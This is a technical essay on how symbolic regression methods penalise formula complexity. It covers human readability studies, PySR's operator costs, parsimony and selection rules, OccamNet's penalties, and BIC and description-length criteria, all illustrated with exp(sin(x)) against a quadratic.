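Formulas at the same position on two fronts can be quite different, so this does not show that the survey score gives better accuracy at equal readability. On the airfoil dataset, the median formula near the accurate end had 13 nodes with the survey score and 5 with plain size. The longer formula had a lower test error (0.519 against 0.586, where always guessing the average gives about 1). But it also lost more points under the survey score (5.5 against 2.3), so by that measure it was slightly harder to read. On the Boston housing data, the survey score also gave longer formulas (9 nodes against 4), but they lost fewer points (4.7 against 7.4). Their test error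 was lower, though not significantly.

Virgolin and colleagues attribute the better fit to a more varied population of formulas during the search, an explanation that has little to do with readability. A score made of four counts can take many more values than a node count, so more formulas can sit on the front without one beating another on both objectives. The variety makes the search less likely to get stuck early.

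The researchers judged readability by inspecting the resulting formulas themselves. They found fewer non-arithmetic operations and fewer nestings, but the search was minimising both. Giving a new group of respondents the same quiz on those formulas would have been a stronger test. The researchers also acknowledge that node count is a simplistic baseline. A sum of hand-set complexity scores, with 3 for a sine and 4 for an exponential, would have been harder to beat.

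### Ten seconds to memorise a formula

Eight years earlier, Icke and Rosenberg (2012), in *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data*, had used a different test. They were studying scatterplots whose axes are formulas, and wanted to know which formulas people could understand. Their 20 participants all had graduate degrees or were studying for one. Each participant saw an expression for 10 seconds, wrote it down from memory, and rated how difficult it was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 1 (very difficult). After five practice expressions, they did this for 25 more, with between 2 and 19 nodes. The operations were arithmetic, logarithms, square roots, exponentials and powers.

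These are six of the 25:

| Expression | Size | Depth | Median difficulty | Recalled correctly (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5·t | 3 | 2 | 0.025 | 20 |
| u·(z + x) | 5 | 3 | 0.2 | 19 |
| e^√log(t²) | 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 19 |
| log(x) + log(y) − log(t) − log(x) | 11 | 5 | 0.375 | 12 |
| ((t·x)/u) − ((y − z)/x) | 11 | 4 | 0.625 | 2 |
| 0.1t + 0.5u + 0.2z + 0.4y + 0.3x | 19 | 5 | 0.75 | 1 |

Participants had almost no trouble with four functions nested inside one another, but 19 of the 20 failed on a weighted sum of five variables, which is about the simplest kind of model in statistics. At equal size, the expression with four logarithms was much easier than the one with only arithmetic.

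Size alone accounted for 79% of the variation in the median ratings, and depth alone for 65%. Icke and Rosenberg then fitted

difficulty = 0.215 + 0.085 × depth + 0.090 × size − 0.257 × blocks − 0.101 × average block size

where a block is a distinguishable piece, such as each of the two products in x·y + z·u. The predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the ratings, though five fitted numbers for 25 expressions leave plenty of room for luck. They conclude that longer and more nested expressions are harder and that a small number of compact blocks helps.

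For the example pair, their equation predicts a difficulty of about 0.18 for exp(sin(x)) and between 0.3 and 0.4 for the quadratic, depending on how one divides it into blocks. This is the opposite order from the quiz. (Their set had exponentials but no sines, and the quiz had sines but no exp, so neither study tested the nested formula's own two functions together.)

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. Copying e^√log(t²) from memory requires remembering a few symbols in order, but nearly everyone needs a calculator to find its value at t = 3, which is about 4.4. The weighted sum is easier to evaluate but harder to copy from memory. If every variable equals 1, anybody can add the five coefficients and get 1.5, but after 10 seconds few people remember which coefficient goes with which letter.

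The participants rated how easy each expression was to understand, as well as how easy it was to remember. But the ratings correlated very closely with recall (0.94), and people who have just failed to write an expression down will probably call it difficult. Scientists rarely have to memorise a formula at a glance, so I would give the quiz more weight for most uses.

### Similar formulas and preferred formulas

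Two newer studies also asked people about formulas, and neither bears directly on whether sines are hard.

Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery*, recruited 23 people who had or were studying for a doctorate. The participants saw a true physics equation next to one found by a program, and rated how close the two were from 1 (completely different) to 5 (equivalent). The researchers compared these ratings with two automatic measures, R² and an edit distance. The edit distance is the smallest number of nodes that must be inserted, deleted or renamed to turn one expression tree into the other, divided by the size of the true equation's tree and capped at 1.

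The ratings were practically uncorrelated with R² (0.005) and had a correlation of −0.416 with edit distance. So when people judge whether two equations express the same law, they go by structure much more than by fit. But the ratings measure resemblance rather than ease of reading, since a participant could give full marks to an unreadable equation that matched an equally unreadable original.

The newest study did ask about interpretability. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy and Complexity*, suspected that length misses something, since a program can return a short, accurate formula that contains sin(sin(cot(x))). They propose a measure of how badly a formula amplifies rounding errors. A computer rounds at every node, and each node also passes on the errors of the nodes below it. If s² is the error variance at a node, relative to that of a single rounding, then

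s² = 1 + Σ κᵢ² sᵢ²

where the sum runs over the node's inputs and κᵢ is the percentage change in the node's output when input i changes by one percent. Variables and constants have s² = 1. The measure averages s² over the data at each node, takes the square root, and reports the base-10 logarithm of the largest result in the tree. A value of 2 means that the formula loses about two significant digits somewhere along the way. For instance, x and 10000x − 9999x are the same function, but the longer form loses about four digits.

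They found that textbook physics equations typically stay below 1, while PySR's formulas, which are about as short, average around 2. They then collected 172 pairs of formulas, each pair for the same dataset with one or two variables. The formulas in a pair differed by at most 2 in complexity and at most 0.02 in R², but by at least 2 in rounding stability. They gave 10 random pairs to each of 108 volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. For each pair, the volunteers saw a plot of the data and both formulas with their accuracy and complexity, and picked the one they found more interpretable.

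Volunteers picked the more stable formula 69.8% of the time. After excluding people who answered too fast, there were 870 valid answers according to the main text and 840 according to the appendix. Agreement between volunteers was only fair, at 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

People still had a clear preference between formulas of equal length and accuracy, so length, which node counts measure, can't be all that matters to them. The result is weaker evidence for penalising particular atoms, because the study doesn't separate the possible causes of instability. The unstable formulas tended to have odd nested structures, but a formula can also become unstable by subtracting two large numbers. The measure also doesn't favour the quadratic in the example pair. Between −0.5 and 0.5 it is about 0.14 for exp(sin(x)) and 0.35 for the quadratic, so both are as stable as a textbook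 equation, and exp(sin(x)) is slightly more stable.

### When the simple atoms are harder to read

The people in these studies mostly read short formulas. The quiz formulas came from trees of depth 4 at most, which allows no more than 31 nodes, so the quiz is weak evidence about how readability changes when a program replaces one sine with a long polynomial. The memory test suggests that this makes formulas harder to read, and a damped oscillation illustrates why.

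Kahlmeyer, Giesen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression*, use the example of a pendulum that slowly comes to rest. Two formulas fit the data well:

- e^(−x) cos(6x)
- a weighted sum of the five cosines from cos(4x) to cos(8x), with weights of 0.06, 0.13, 0.30, 0.23 and 0.08 in that order

Anyone who knows the two functions can immediately read the product e^(−x)cos(6x) as an oscillation, cos(6x), that shrinks as e^(−x) decays. The sum of cosines can't be read this way, although it weights and adds only one kind of atom. Sparse regression would return such a sum if its dictionary contained only cosines.

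Reading the formulas also lets a person work out what happens later. At x = 2π, about 6.3, all five cosines are back at 1, so the sum returns to its starting value of 0.80. By then the product has shrunk to about 0.002, as expected for a damped pendulum.

A polynomial does no better, because the damped oscillation crosses zero six times between x = 0 and x = 3. A polynomial that follows it needs at least degree 6, and a close fit needs a higher degree. Under the quiz score from Virgolin and colleagues, e^(−x) cos(6x) gets 68.0 if −x is stored as −1 times x. A polynomial of degree 6 gets 68.1 even in its most compact form, one of degree 7 gets 66.3, and the sum of cosines gets 45.8. The quiz score therefore handles this case correctly, but a method that bans exponentials or gives them a very large weight would not.

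Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, describe a case where a simple formula left out part of the function behind the data. On a standard synthetic test problem, PySR always returned x₁·x₂, with an R² of 0.997, while the true function was √(x₀² + (x₁x₂ − 1/(x₁x₃))²). The short formula is easy to explain, but it omits x₀ and x₃, which a domain expert might have cared about.

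Mayrhuber and colleagues also tested a substitute for human readers. One language model described a formula in words, at one of five levels of detail, and a second copy of the model tried to reconstruct the formula from the description alone. If the reconstruction was too far off, the first copy tried again with more detail. This procedure succeeded in 84% of 250 runs. Longer formulas tended to need more detailed descriptions, but the correlation was only 0.28 for formulas of 3 to 17 nodes. The model was small (Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters), and on four of the five datasets, results varied more between repeated attempts at the same formula than between different formulas. The test is therefore weak evidence about the formulas and doesn't show how easily people can read them. Mayrhuber and colleagues list a study with humans as future work.

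### What the reader already knows

The sine function is hard to compute by hand but very familiar to physicists. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, argues that an equation's readability depends on its building blocks, length and context. He lists exp(x) and sin(x) among the normal building blocks of readable equations, along with plus and times, because they summarise a complicated operation or solve a common equation. By this argument, replacing exp(x) with the first few terms of its power series makes a formula harder to read, because the reader no longer recognises the exponential.

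Context can matter more than either of the other two factors. The de Broglie relation λ = h/p gives the wavelength of a particle from its momentum p and a constant h. It is about as simple as an equation can be, but a reader who doesn't know that particles have wavelengths won't understand it. Wetzel also points out that the central equation of particle physics fits on a coffee mug only because each symbol stands for a group of more complicated objects. A complexity score computed only from a formula's tree can't account for what the reader knows or what the symbols stand for.

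Other work suggests that one score can't suit every reader. *SRBench++*, a benchmark of 12 symbolic regression methods, used expert judgements because size is only one of many factors experts consider when judging how interpretable a model is. *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (2021) describes a program that collects its user's feedback on formulas during the search and uses it to learn how interpretable that user finds a formula. In a test, it learned a separate estimate for each of 61 engineering students.

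This fits Cranmer's view that the weights should depend on the reader. The quiz average, taken over 334 people with mixed backgrounds, is a reasonable starting point for a formula that a mixed audience will read, but a poor guide to what a specialist finds hard.

### What the reader wants to do

Even for one reader, whether simple functions make a formula easier to read depends on the task. *Beyond Size-Based Metrics* (Kacprzyk and van der Schaar, 2025) defines complexity by how hard it is to work out what happens to the output, across all situations, when a single input changes. This task is common in physics and risk scoring.

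The force between two electric charges is proportional to q₁q₂/r², so doubling the distance r cuts the force to a quarter, whatever the charges are. Similarly, adding 1 to x₁ in exp(0.7x₁ + 0.2x₂) roughly doubles the output, whatever x₂ is. But adding 1 to x₁ in the polynomial x₁x₂ + x₁² changes the output by x₂ + 2x₁ + 1, which depends on the starting values of both variables. It is therefore easier to predict the effect of changing x₁ in the exponential than in the polynomial, although the polynomial uses only arithmetic and would get a higher quiz score.

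Earlier work by Kacprzyk and van der Schaar on shape arithmetic expressions points the same way. They give two rules for building a formula that stays understandable. First, any function of a single variable is understandable, because a person can plot it, and so is any one-variable function applied to an understandable part. Second, an arithmetic operation may join two understandable parts only if they have no variables in common, so that a reader can study each part separately and combine the results. If one part ranges from 0 to 2 and the other from 1 to 5, their sum covers exactly the range from 1 to 7. When both parts contain x₁, they can't vary independently, and the true range may be narrower.

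They defend these rules with arguments and with general research on how people solve problems. They also show that the rules aren't very restrictive in physics, since 86 of 100 equations from the Feynman collection can be written in this form.

Both formulas in the example pair satisfy these rules, since each is a function of x alone and a person can plot it. The sum x₁x₂ + x₁ breaks the rules because x₁ appears on both sides of the plus sign, but the equivalent x₁(x₂ + 1) obeys them. The difficulty here comes from repeated variables. Polynomials in several variables often repeat them, and a penalty on sines and exponentials steers a search towards polynomials.

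## Setting the penalty by hand

PySR leaves it to its users to decide how much a complicated building block should cost. They have four controls: a cost for each operator, an overall penalty strength, limits on size, and limits on nesting. PySR's *API Reference* lists the current defaults:

| Control | Name in PySR | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each operator, constant and variable | `complexity_of_operators` and two similar settings | 1 |
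| Penalty strength λ | `parsimony` | 0 |
| Largest complexity of a formula | `maxsize` | 30 |
| Largest complexity of an operator's argument | `constraints` | no limit |
| Nesting of one operator in another | `nested_constraints` | no limit |

These defaults penalise a sine as much as a plus sign, and many people keep them. According to PySR's release notes, as reproduced by the software-security service Safety CLI, the developer raised the size limit from 20 to 30 after noticing how many people use the defaults.

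### The cost of an operator

If exp and sin each have complexity c and everything else has complexity 1, exp(sin(x)) has complexity 1 + 2c, so the quadratic, at 9, is less complex once c is above 4. In PySR, c has to reach about 4.25, because PySR accepts fractional complexities but rounds the total to a whole number. At c = 4.2, the nested formula's total of 9.4 rounds to 9, which ties with the quadratic, so PySR keeps whichever formula fits better.

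The break-even point moves with the other costs. If a variable costs v and a constant costs k, the nested formula costs 2c + v and the quadratic costs 4 + 3v + 2k, so the quadratic is cheaper when

c > 2 + v + k.

Doubling the cost of constants, which a user might do to discourage overfitting, therefore raises the threshold from 4 to 5. PySR's *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data*, the program's home page, has a demonstration in which constants cost 2, division costs 2 and exp costs 3. If sin also cost 3, exp(sin(x)) would cost 7 and the quadratic 12. Someone who copied these numbers to steer the search away from exponentials would still find exp(sin(x)) much cheaper. (The developers offer the example only as a tour of the features.)

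In the quiz by Virgolin and colleagues, a sine lowered the readability score about six times as much as a plus sign did, which suggests a c of about 6. But they also fitted a separate drop in the score for nesting, which a penalty per operator can't express. To penalise nesting, a user has to write a function that computes the complexity of the whole expression, which PySR also accepts. The function could use Kommenda's rules, for example.

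Users can also define new operators, each with a complexity of 1 unless they set another value. Cranmer explains that, apart from its rules for simplifying algebra, PySR does not distinguish a plus sign from a Bessel function, a special function from classical physics. If a user defines the operator q(x) = 1 + x + x²/2, the quadratic has a complexity of 2, so it counts as simpler than exp(sin(x)), which has a complexity of 3, even though the complexity of sine is unchanged. Defining an operator this way is sometimes justified, even though it looks like cheating. Astrophysicists often use broken power laws, whose exponent changes at some threshold, and a single low-complexity operator fairly reflects how they read the formula.

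### The penalty strength

Cranmer describes a different mechanism that PySR uses when λ is at its default of zero. PySR counts how many formulas of each complexity have appeared recently, and multiplies a candidate's error by a factor that grows exponentially with the count for its complexity. If the population fills up with formulas of complexity 20, they start to lose to formulas of complexity 8 or 25. This stops the search from settling too early on one kind of formula, but it does not favour simple ones.

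PySR's *Tuning and Workflow Tips* gives the developer's rule of thumb for choosing a positive λ, which is to divide the lowest expected loss by 5 to 10. For an expected MSE of about 0.001, λ would be between 0.0001 and 0.0002. Each extra unit of complexity then has to lower the MSE by 10 to 20 percent of its final value. The rule also solves the problem with units, because λ scales with the loss.

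For the example pair, suppose c = 6 and the measurement scatter is 0.05. The lowest MSE to expect is 0.05² = 0.0025, so λ lies between a tenth and a fifth of that, or 0.00025 to 0.0005. The nested formula has 4 more units of complexity than the quadratic, which add at least 0.001 to its score, but it lowers the MSE by only about 0.000007, so the quadratic wins easily. The quadratic would lose only if the scatter were below about 0.003 (with λ at a fifth of the lowest MSE) or 0.004 (with λ at a tenth). With c = 1, however, exp(sin(x)) is both simpler and more accurate, so no positive λ can favour the quadratic.

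The rule requires the user to know the approximate noise level in advance. It also affects only the search. PySR stores the most accurate formula it finds at each complexity, and the user or a selection rule picks from that list afterwards.

### Limits that no fit can overcome

A better fit can outweigh a penalty but not a hard limit, because PySR checks the limits each time it alters a formula and rejects any alteration that breaks one. The developer therefore suggests setting the size limit slightly above the target, for example 35 for a formula of size 30, so that the search can pass through longer intermediate forms.

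The size limit applies to complexity, not the number of nodes, so raising an operator's cost also leaves room for fewer nodes in formulas that use it. For example, a·sin(bx) has 6 nodes. A formula of complexity 30 can hold a sum of four such terms at the default cost, but only two at c = 6.

A second kind of limit caps the complexity of an operator's arguments. In an example from PySR's *Features and Options*, an exponent may have a complexity of at most 1, so it must be a single constant or variable. This allows (x + 3)^5.5 but not 5.5^(x + 3), and the developer finds that it helps a lot in getting interpretable equations. The same example limits a cosine's argument to a complexity of 5, which allows cos(2x + 1), whose argument has five nodes, but not cos(2x + exp(x)), whose argument has six.

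With default complexities, the same limit on exp would allow exp(sin(x)), since sin(x) has a complexity of 2. At c = 6, sin(x) has a complexity of 7, so the limit would exclude exp(sin(x)). A limit of 1 would exclude it for any value of c, but it would also exclude exp(2x).

Nesting limits are more precise. A user can forbid sin anywhere inside exp, which removes exp(sin(x)) and exp(2 + sin(x)) but still allows exp(2x). The developer usually forbids sines and cosines inside one another, because the search seems to produce such nests often. That is a sensible default for most data, but some real signals contain nested sines. FM radio, for example, transmits sound as a wave of the form sin(at + b·sin(dt)). A ban on exponentials and logarithms inside a cosine would have ruled out every better fit that Kacprzyk and van der Schaar list for the aluminium curve.

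Practitioners choose very different limits. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow*, a nuclear-physics study, caps formulas at a complexity of 20. It allows no other power inside a fourth power and only a square inside a cube, so that nested powers cannot go beyond the eighth order. One of the ready-made settings in *pysr configs* allows a complexity of 60, forbids a division inside a division and a power inside a power, and then selects the most accurate formula.

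### Picking one formula from the front

When the search ends, PySR has a list of formulas, from simple and inaccurate to complex and accurate. On its home page, the developers generate 100 data points from 2.5382·cos(x₃) + x₀² − 0.5, with three irrelevant inputs added, and get this list (rounded here):

| Formula | Complexity | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.43 | 1 | 42.35 | 0 |
| x₀² | 3 | 3.44 | 1.26 |
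| x₀² − 0.28 | 5 | 3.36 | 0.01 |
| x₀² + cos(x₃) | 6 | 1.37 | 0.90 |
| x₀² + 2.46·cos(x₃) | 8 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| x₀² + 2.54·(cos(x₃) − 0.197) | 10 | 0.00 | infinite |

The score measures how much accuracy each added unit of complexity buys:

score = −(change in ln(loss)) / (change in complexity),

where both changes are relative to the previous formula on the list. From the constant to x₀², the loss falls by a factor of 12.3. The natural logarithm of 12.3 is 2.51, and dividing by the 2 added units gives 1.26. The last formula has no error left, so its score is infinite and PySR picks it.

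If the search had stopped one step earlier, the formula with the highest score would have been x₀², although its loss is 14 times that of the most accurate formula. PySR's default rule, called "best", first discards every formula whose loss is more than 1.5 times the lowest on the list, then picks the highest-scoring formula that is left. Here it would pick x₀² + 2.46·cos(x₃), the only formula remaining. Users can also choose the highest score without the filter, or the lowest loss.

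To see how this rule affects the example pair, suppose that a search with c = 6 has ended with the four formulas below, and that the measurements, again between −0.5 and 0.5, have a scatter of 0.01.

| Formula | Complexity | Expected loss | Score | Within 1.5 times the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 1 | 0.0844 | 0 | no |
| x + 1.04 | 3 | 0.00134 | 2.07 | no |
| 1 + x + x·x/2 | 9 | 0.000107 | 0.42 | yes |
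| exp(sin(x)) | 13 | 0.000100 | 0.02 | yes |

PySR picks the quadratic here. If the scatter is below about 0.004, the quadratic no longer passes the filter and PySR picks exp(sin(x)), whatever complexity is assigned to a sine, as long as the formula stays within the size limit. If the scatter is above about 0.05, the straight line passes the filter, and PySR picks it because it has the highest score. The complexity assigned to a sine determines whether the quadratic is on the list. With the default settings it isn't, because exp(sin(x)) has a complexity of 3 and fits better. The scatter and the factor of 1.5 then determine which formula on the list PySR picks.

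A selection rule can also drop a variable. The nuclear physicists wanted a formula that predicts a property of colliding nuclei from two measured flow quantities, but for one dataset the formula they selected contained only one of them. The two quantities are strongly anticorrelated, so the physicists think adding the second reduced the error too little to justify the extra complexity.

Another common choice is the knee point, where the front bends. Before it, each added node improves accuracy a lot, and after it much less. *EvoMO-SR* (Rossetti, Bäck and colleagues, 2026) compares this choice with two others. In its system, a language model writes candidate formulas as Python code and an optimiser fits the constants. The program then selects survivors by Pareto front, with error on one axis and node count on the other. The main benchmark has 129 problems, made by adding invented terms to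 known scientific equations.

They picked formulas by lowest training error, by knee point and by lowest complexity. Picking by lowest training error also gave the lowest error on new data, both inside and outside the training range. All three rules did poorly on similarity to the true formula, and none did better than the others, so this comparison doesn't support the idea that the knee point marks the true equation.

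The knee looks like the best choice on only one of the four fronts they plot, for a problem from materials science. On the other three, going past the knee lowers the error by several more orders of magnitude. Errors can fall that far only when the data contain almost no noise. With noisy measurements, the front should flatten at the noise level, and the knee would probably be a better guide.

Rossetti and colleagues also switched off the complexity objective during the search. The simplest version of their system then returned formulas averaging 122 and 171 nodes on two simulated oscillators, compared with 60 and 94 with the objective on. The shorter formulas had about 3 and 14 times the error within the training range, but outside it their error was slightly lower on one oscillator and about 3.5 times lower on the other. These results come from five runs each. In every run, the instructions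 to the language model included a strong preference for shorter, elegant equations, so asking for simplicity did not achieve much without a numerical penalty. Even 60 nodes is about twice the length of the longest formulas the quiz could have contained.

### Penalties that only break ties

A penalty can also be so small that it matters only when two formulas fit about equally well. *Fast Neural Models for Symbolic Regression at Scale* (Costa, Dangovski and colleagues, 2020) presents OccamNet, a neural network that assigns a probability to every formula it can express. During training it samples formulas and raises the probability of those that fit well. Each data point adds to a formula's fitness. The amount is largest when the prediction is exact and falls along a bell curve as the error grows. The user sets the width of the curve, σ.

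Costa and colleagues then subtract a penalty, which they express as a fraction of the highest possible fitness:

- about 0.1 for each function in the formula;
- about 0.15 for each constant;
- about 0.7 for operations that cancel out, such as x/x;
- about 0.3, scaled by severity, for functions that barely vary on the data, such as cos(x/2) when x is between −1 and 1.

The two large weights are for implicit equations such as x₀x₁ = 1, where any formula that always equals 1 fits perfectly. They push the fitness of most such formulas below zero, and training then makes those formulas less likely. According to Costa and colleagues, the two small weights hardly matter when one formula fits well and another doesn't, but are enough to favour the simpler of two equivalent formulas.

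Whether these errors count as small depends on σ. A formula loses a tenth of the highest possible fitness when its errors are about 0.46σ, so adding a function raises the score only if it removes errors of roughly half of σ. If σ is 0.1, the quadratic's errors of up to 0.01 lower its fitness by at most half a percent of the maximum. The two example formulas then fit almost equally well, and the penalties decide between them. The nested formula has two functions and loses 0.2, while the quadratic has four functions and two constants and loses 0.7. exp(sin(x)) therefore scores higher, because OccamNet penalises a plus sign as much as a sine.

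The PySR rule of thumb gives a much stronger penalty. With λ at a fifth of the expected loss, a formula that is 4 units simpler is chosen even if its MSE is up to 80 percent higher. Such a penalty can lead to rejecting a clearly better fit, so the user needs a reason to trust the complexity values assigned to the building blocks.

### Whether users should set the penalty

The best reason to let people set the penalties is that they know things the data don't contain. Cranmer points out that epidemiologists routinely use exponentials to model the growth and decay of a disease, but rarely need a Bessel function. An epidemiologist could reasonably leave the penalty for exp at 1 and set a higher one for the Bessel function. PySR also accepts a separate penalty for each variable, so a user could set a higher one for a quantity that is expensive to measure. Such preferences can't be calculated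 from the expression tree.

The default penalties are also a choice. Giving every building block a penalty of 1 treats a Bessel function as being as easy to read as a plus sign, but almost all readers find it harder. A rough guess for the Bessel function, such as c = 6, is probably closer to most readers' experience.

The main objection is that the answer depends on the user's choices, including some that look harmless. Adding a square operator lowers the break-even cost in the example from 4 to 3.5, and doubling the cost of constants raises it to 5. Cranmer calls the choice of rule for picking the final formula "somewhat arbitrary", and he compared PySR with other programs on whole fronts to avoid depending on that choice.

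Leaving out an operator can also backfire. The developer of PySR suggests using sin without cos, since the search can always add a phase shift. Costa and colleagues tried something similar with OccamNet, fitting cos(x) using only sin, addition, division and the constants 2 and π. They expected sin(x + π/2), but the program always returned sin(2x)/(2·sin(x)). This equals cos(x) wherever sin(x) isn't zero, but it is longer and divides by zero at x = 0. PySR might do better, but users of any such program should check the formulas it returns.

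Users may also be tempted to adjust the penalty after seeing the results. The developer describes watching the equations appear, stopping the run, changing the settings and starting again. This is practical, but a user who raises the penalty on sines each time one appears will end up with a polynomial whatever the data are like. The polynomial may still be the most useful formula, but the user can't present it as something the search discovered. Fixing the penalties before the first run, or publishing the whole front along with the settings, would at least let other people judge the result.

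The search is partly random even with fixed settings, so comparing two penalties from one run each tells a user little. In the nuclear-physics study, R² on one dataset ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 over five runs. To choose the formulas they published, the physicists made 25 runs, discarded formulas that diverge within the range of the data, and favoured formulas that kept recurring. When R² values were similar, they preferred the simpler formula. The same penalties may also lead to a different result after a software upgrade. PySR's *Migrating from v1 to v2* lists several new search defaults, including a rise from 0.0259 to 0.2 in the probability of combining two formulas.

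Careful users can deal with most of these problems, but they still have no principled reason to set the penalty for a sine at 6 rather than 5, or to let one unit of complexity offset a particular amount of error. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo propose using the description length to avoid both choices.

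## Deriving the penalty from description length and prior probability

A Pareto front measures error in the squared units of y and complexity in nodes, so it doesn't show how much extra error is worth accepting to remove one node. Desmond (2025) objects to current practice on this ground in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*. Users need a second rule, such as the knee point or PySR's score, to pick a formula from the front. He finds "no rigorous justification" for these rules and points out that they can radically change which formula is selected.

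PySR's score can fail even when the true formula is a constant. The simplest formula on the list always has a score of zero, so a rule that picks the highest score will practically never pick a constant. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo generated data from y = 31 plus noise, with 10, 100 or 1,000 points and four levels of noise. PySR with default settings returned something more complicated than a constant every time, while their own program always returned a constant. More data doesn't fix this kind of problem. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023), in *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, note that the fit term grows roughly in proportion to the number of points for every formula, so the ranking by score need not move towards the true formula.

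### A price for each constant

Probability theory offers a common unit. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a formula f produced the data D is

P(f | D) ∝ P(f) × P(D | f)

Here P(f) is the formula's prior probability, or how plausible it is before anyone looks at the data. P(D | f) is the probability of the data under the formula, averaged over all the values its constants could take.

The averaging already penalises constants. A formula with many constants may fit very well at one combination of values, but it fits badly at most others, and those count too. As the number of data points N grows, the range of values that fit well shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for each constant. Each constant therefore multiplies the average by a factor of about 1/√N. Taking logarithms and multiplying by −2 gives the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

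BIC = −2 ln L + p ln N

where p is the number of fitted constants and L is the likelihood, the probability of the data with the constants at their best values. If the errors follow a bell curve of unknown width, −2 ln L equals N ln(MSE) plus a number that is the same for every formula, so it is enough to compare

N ln(MSE) + p ln N

and the lowest value wins. The older Akaike information criterion (AIC) has 2p in place of p ln N, a weaker penalty once there are eight or more data points.

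BIC doesn't require anyone to choose a penalty strength. The units of y don't affect how it ranks formulas either, because changing from metres to millimetres adds the same amount to N ln(MSE) for every formula. Bastiani, Kirby and colleagues (2026), in *Complexity-Aware Deep Symbolic Regression with Robust Risk-Seeking Policy Gradients*, train a neural network to write formulas and base its reward on BIC so that nobody has to tune the trade-off between accuracy and complexity by hand.

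However, BIC has no term for building blocks. Kronberger, de França and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guiding Multi-Objective Genetic Programming with Description Length Improves Symbolic Regression Solutions* that a search can wrap a formula in more and more sines without adding a constant, so any improvement in fit improves the BIC score. In the example pair, with 100 data points, BIC penalises a + bx + cx² by 3 × ln 100 = 13.8 more than exp(sin(x)), because the first formula has three fitted constants and the second has none.

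### Description length, term by term

Desmond's remedy is to score each formula by its description length, which measures the formula and its errors in the same unit. The unit here is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. His formula is

DL = −ln L + k ln m + Σ ln cⱼ + Σ (½ ln Iᵢ + ln |θᵢ| − ½ ln 3)

- *Errors*, −ln L. The better the formula fits, the fewer nats it takes to correct its predictions.
- *Structure*, k ln m. The tree has k nodes and uses m distinct symbols. There are mᵏ ways to fill k places with m symbols, and picking out one of them takes ln(mᵏ) = k ln m nats.
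- *Whole numbers*, Σ ln cⱼ. These are fixed numbers such as the 2 in x²/2, so a 2 costs 0.69 nats.
- *Fitted constants*, the last sum. Each constant θᵢ costs more if it is large or if the formula needs it to many digits. Iᵢ is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as the constant moves away from its best value.

The last term comes from choosing how coarsely to round the constant. A coarsely rounded constant takes fewer nats to state but makes the errors larger, and the total length is shortest when the rounding step is √(12/I). Suppose somebody measures a quantity 100 times with a scatter of 0.05 and finds 1.04. Then I = 100/0.05² = 40,000 and the best step is about 0.017. The number 1.04 is 60 such steps, so stating it takes ln 60 = 4.1 nats, plus 0.7 for the sign. With 10,000 measurements the step is ten times finer and the length rises from 4.8 to 7.1 nats.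 This increase of 2.3 nats equals the increase in ½ ln N, which is half of BIC's penalty for one constant.

The description length can therefore replace both λ and the rule for picking a formula from the front. It also has a clear minimum. On Desmond's data, the error keeps falling as formulas get longer, but the description length eventually rises again.

### A sine costs as much as a plus sign

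The structure term, k ln m, depends only on the number of nodes, k, and the number of distinct symbols, m. It penalises longer formulas, but it penalises a sine no more than a plus sign.

The description-length penalty doesn't account for nesting either. Desmond gives the example of an oscillating system that might follow sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) or sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)). Both formulas have 5 nodes and 4 distinct symbols, so both get a penalty of 5 ln 4 = 6.9 nats, although physicists use sums of sines all the time and nested sines very rarely. In the quiz by Virgolin and colleagues, the nesting alone would lower the second formula's score by 4.5 points.

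Adding a sine can increase the description length more if the formula has no other sine. The formula exp(x) + x has 4 nodes and 3 distinct symbols. Changing it to exp(x) + exp(x) raises the description length of its structure from 4.4 to 5.5 nats, while changing it to exp(x) + sin(x) raises it to 6.9, because each node takes slightly more information to specify when there are more distinct symbols. The extra increase comes from the variety of symbols, so an exponential would have the same effect in a formula made of sines.

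For the example pair, the result is the opposite of what the quiz suggests:

| Formula | Nodes | Distinct symbols | Structure and whole numbers (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(sin(x)) | 3 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 1 + x + x·x/2 | 9 | 5 | 15.2 |

This counts constants as one more kind of symbol. A difference of 11.9 nats in description length makes exp(sin(x)) about 140,000 times more probable than the quadratic before any data are seen. If the quadratic had generated the data, with x between −0.5 and 0.5 and a scatter of 0.05, it would take about 8,000 measurements for its better fit to outweigh that difference. With fitted constants, the quadratic would be further behind.

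Description length also depends on the dictionary. If the dictionary contains tan, the formula tan(x) has a description length of 2 ln 2 = 1.4 nats. Without tan, the same function becomes sin(x)/cos(x), which takes 6.9 nats.

In cosmology, Desmond and his colleagues looked for a formula for the squared expansion rate of the universe as a function of x = 1 + z, where the redshift z measures how much the expansion has stretched the light from a distant object. Standard theory gives θ₀ + θ₁x³, which has 7 nodes. With data on 1,590 supernovae, θ₀xˣ, which has 5 nodes, gave the shortest description. It was 4.9 nats shorter than the standard formula's, or odds of 136 to 1. The two formulas behave almost identically over the redshifts in the data, so the shorter one scores better because of its structure, even though hardly any physicist would expect a variable raised to its own power there.

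### The exchange rate between atoms and error

To make sines more expensive, a user can put complexity weights into BIC. If W is the total weight of a formula's atoms, the score becomes

N ln(MSE) + W ln N

(S2KAN, a method for choosing atoms inside a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, uses the same criterion.) An extra atom of weight w then raises the second term by w ln N, so it improves the score only if it lowers ln(MSE) by more than

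w × ln(N) / N

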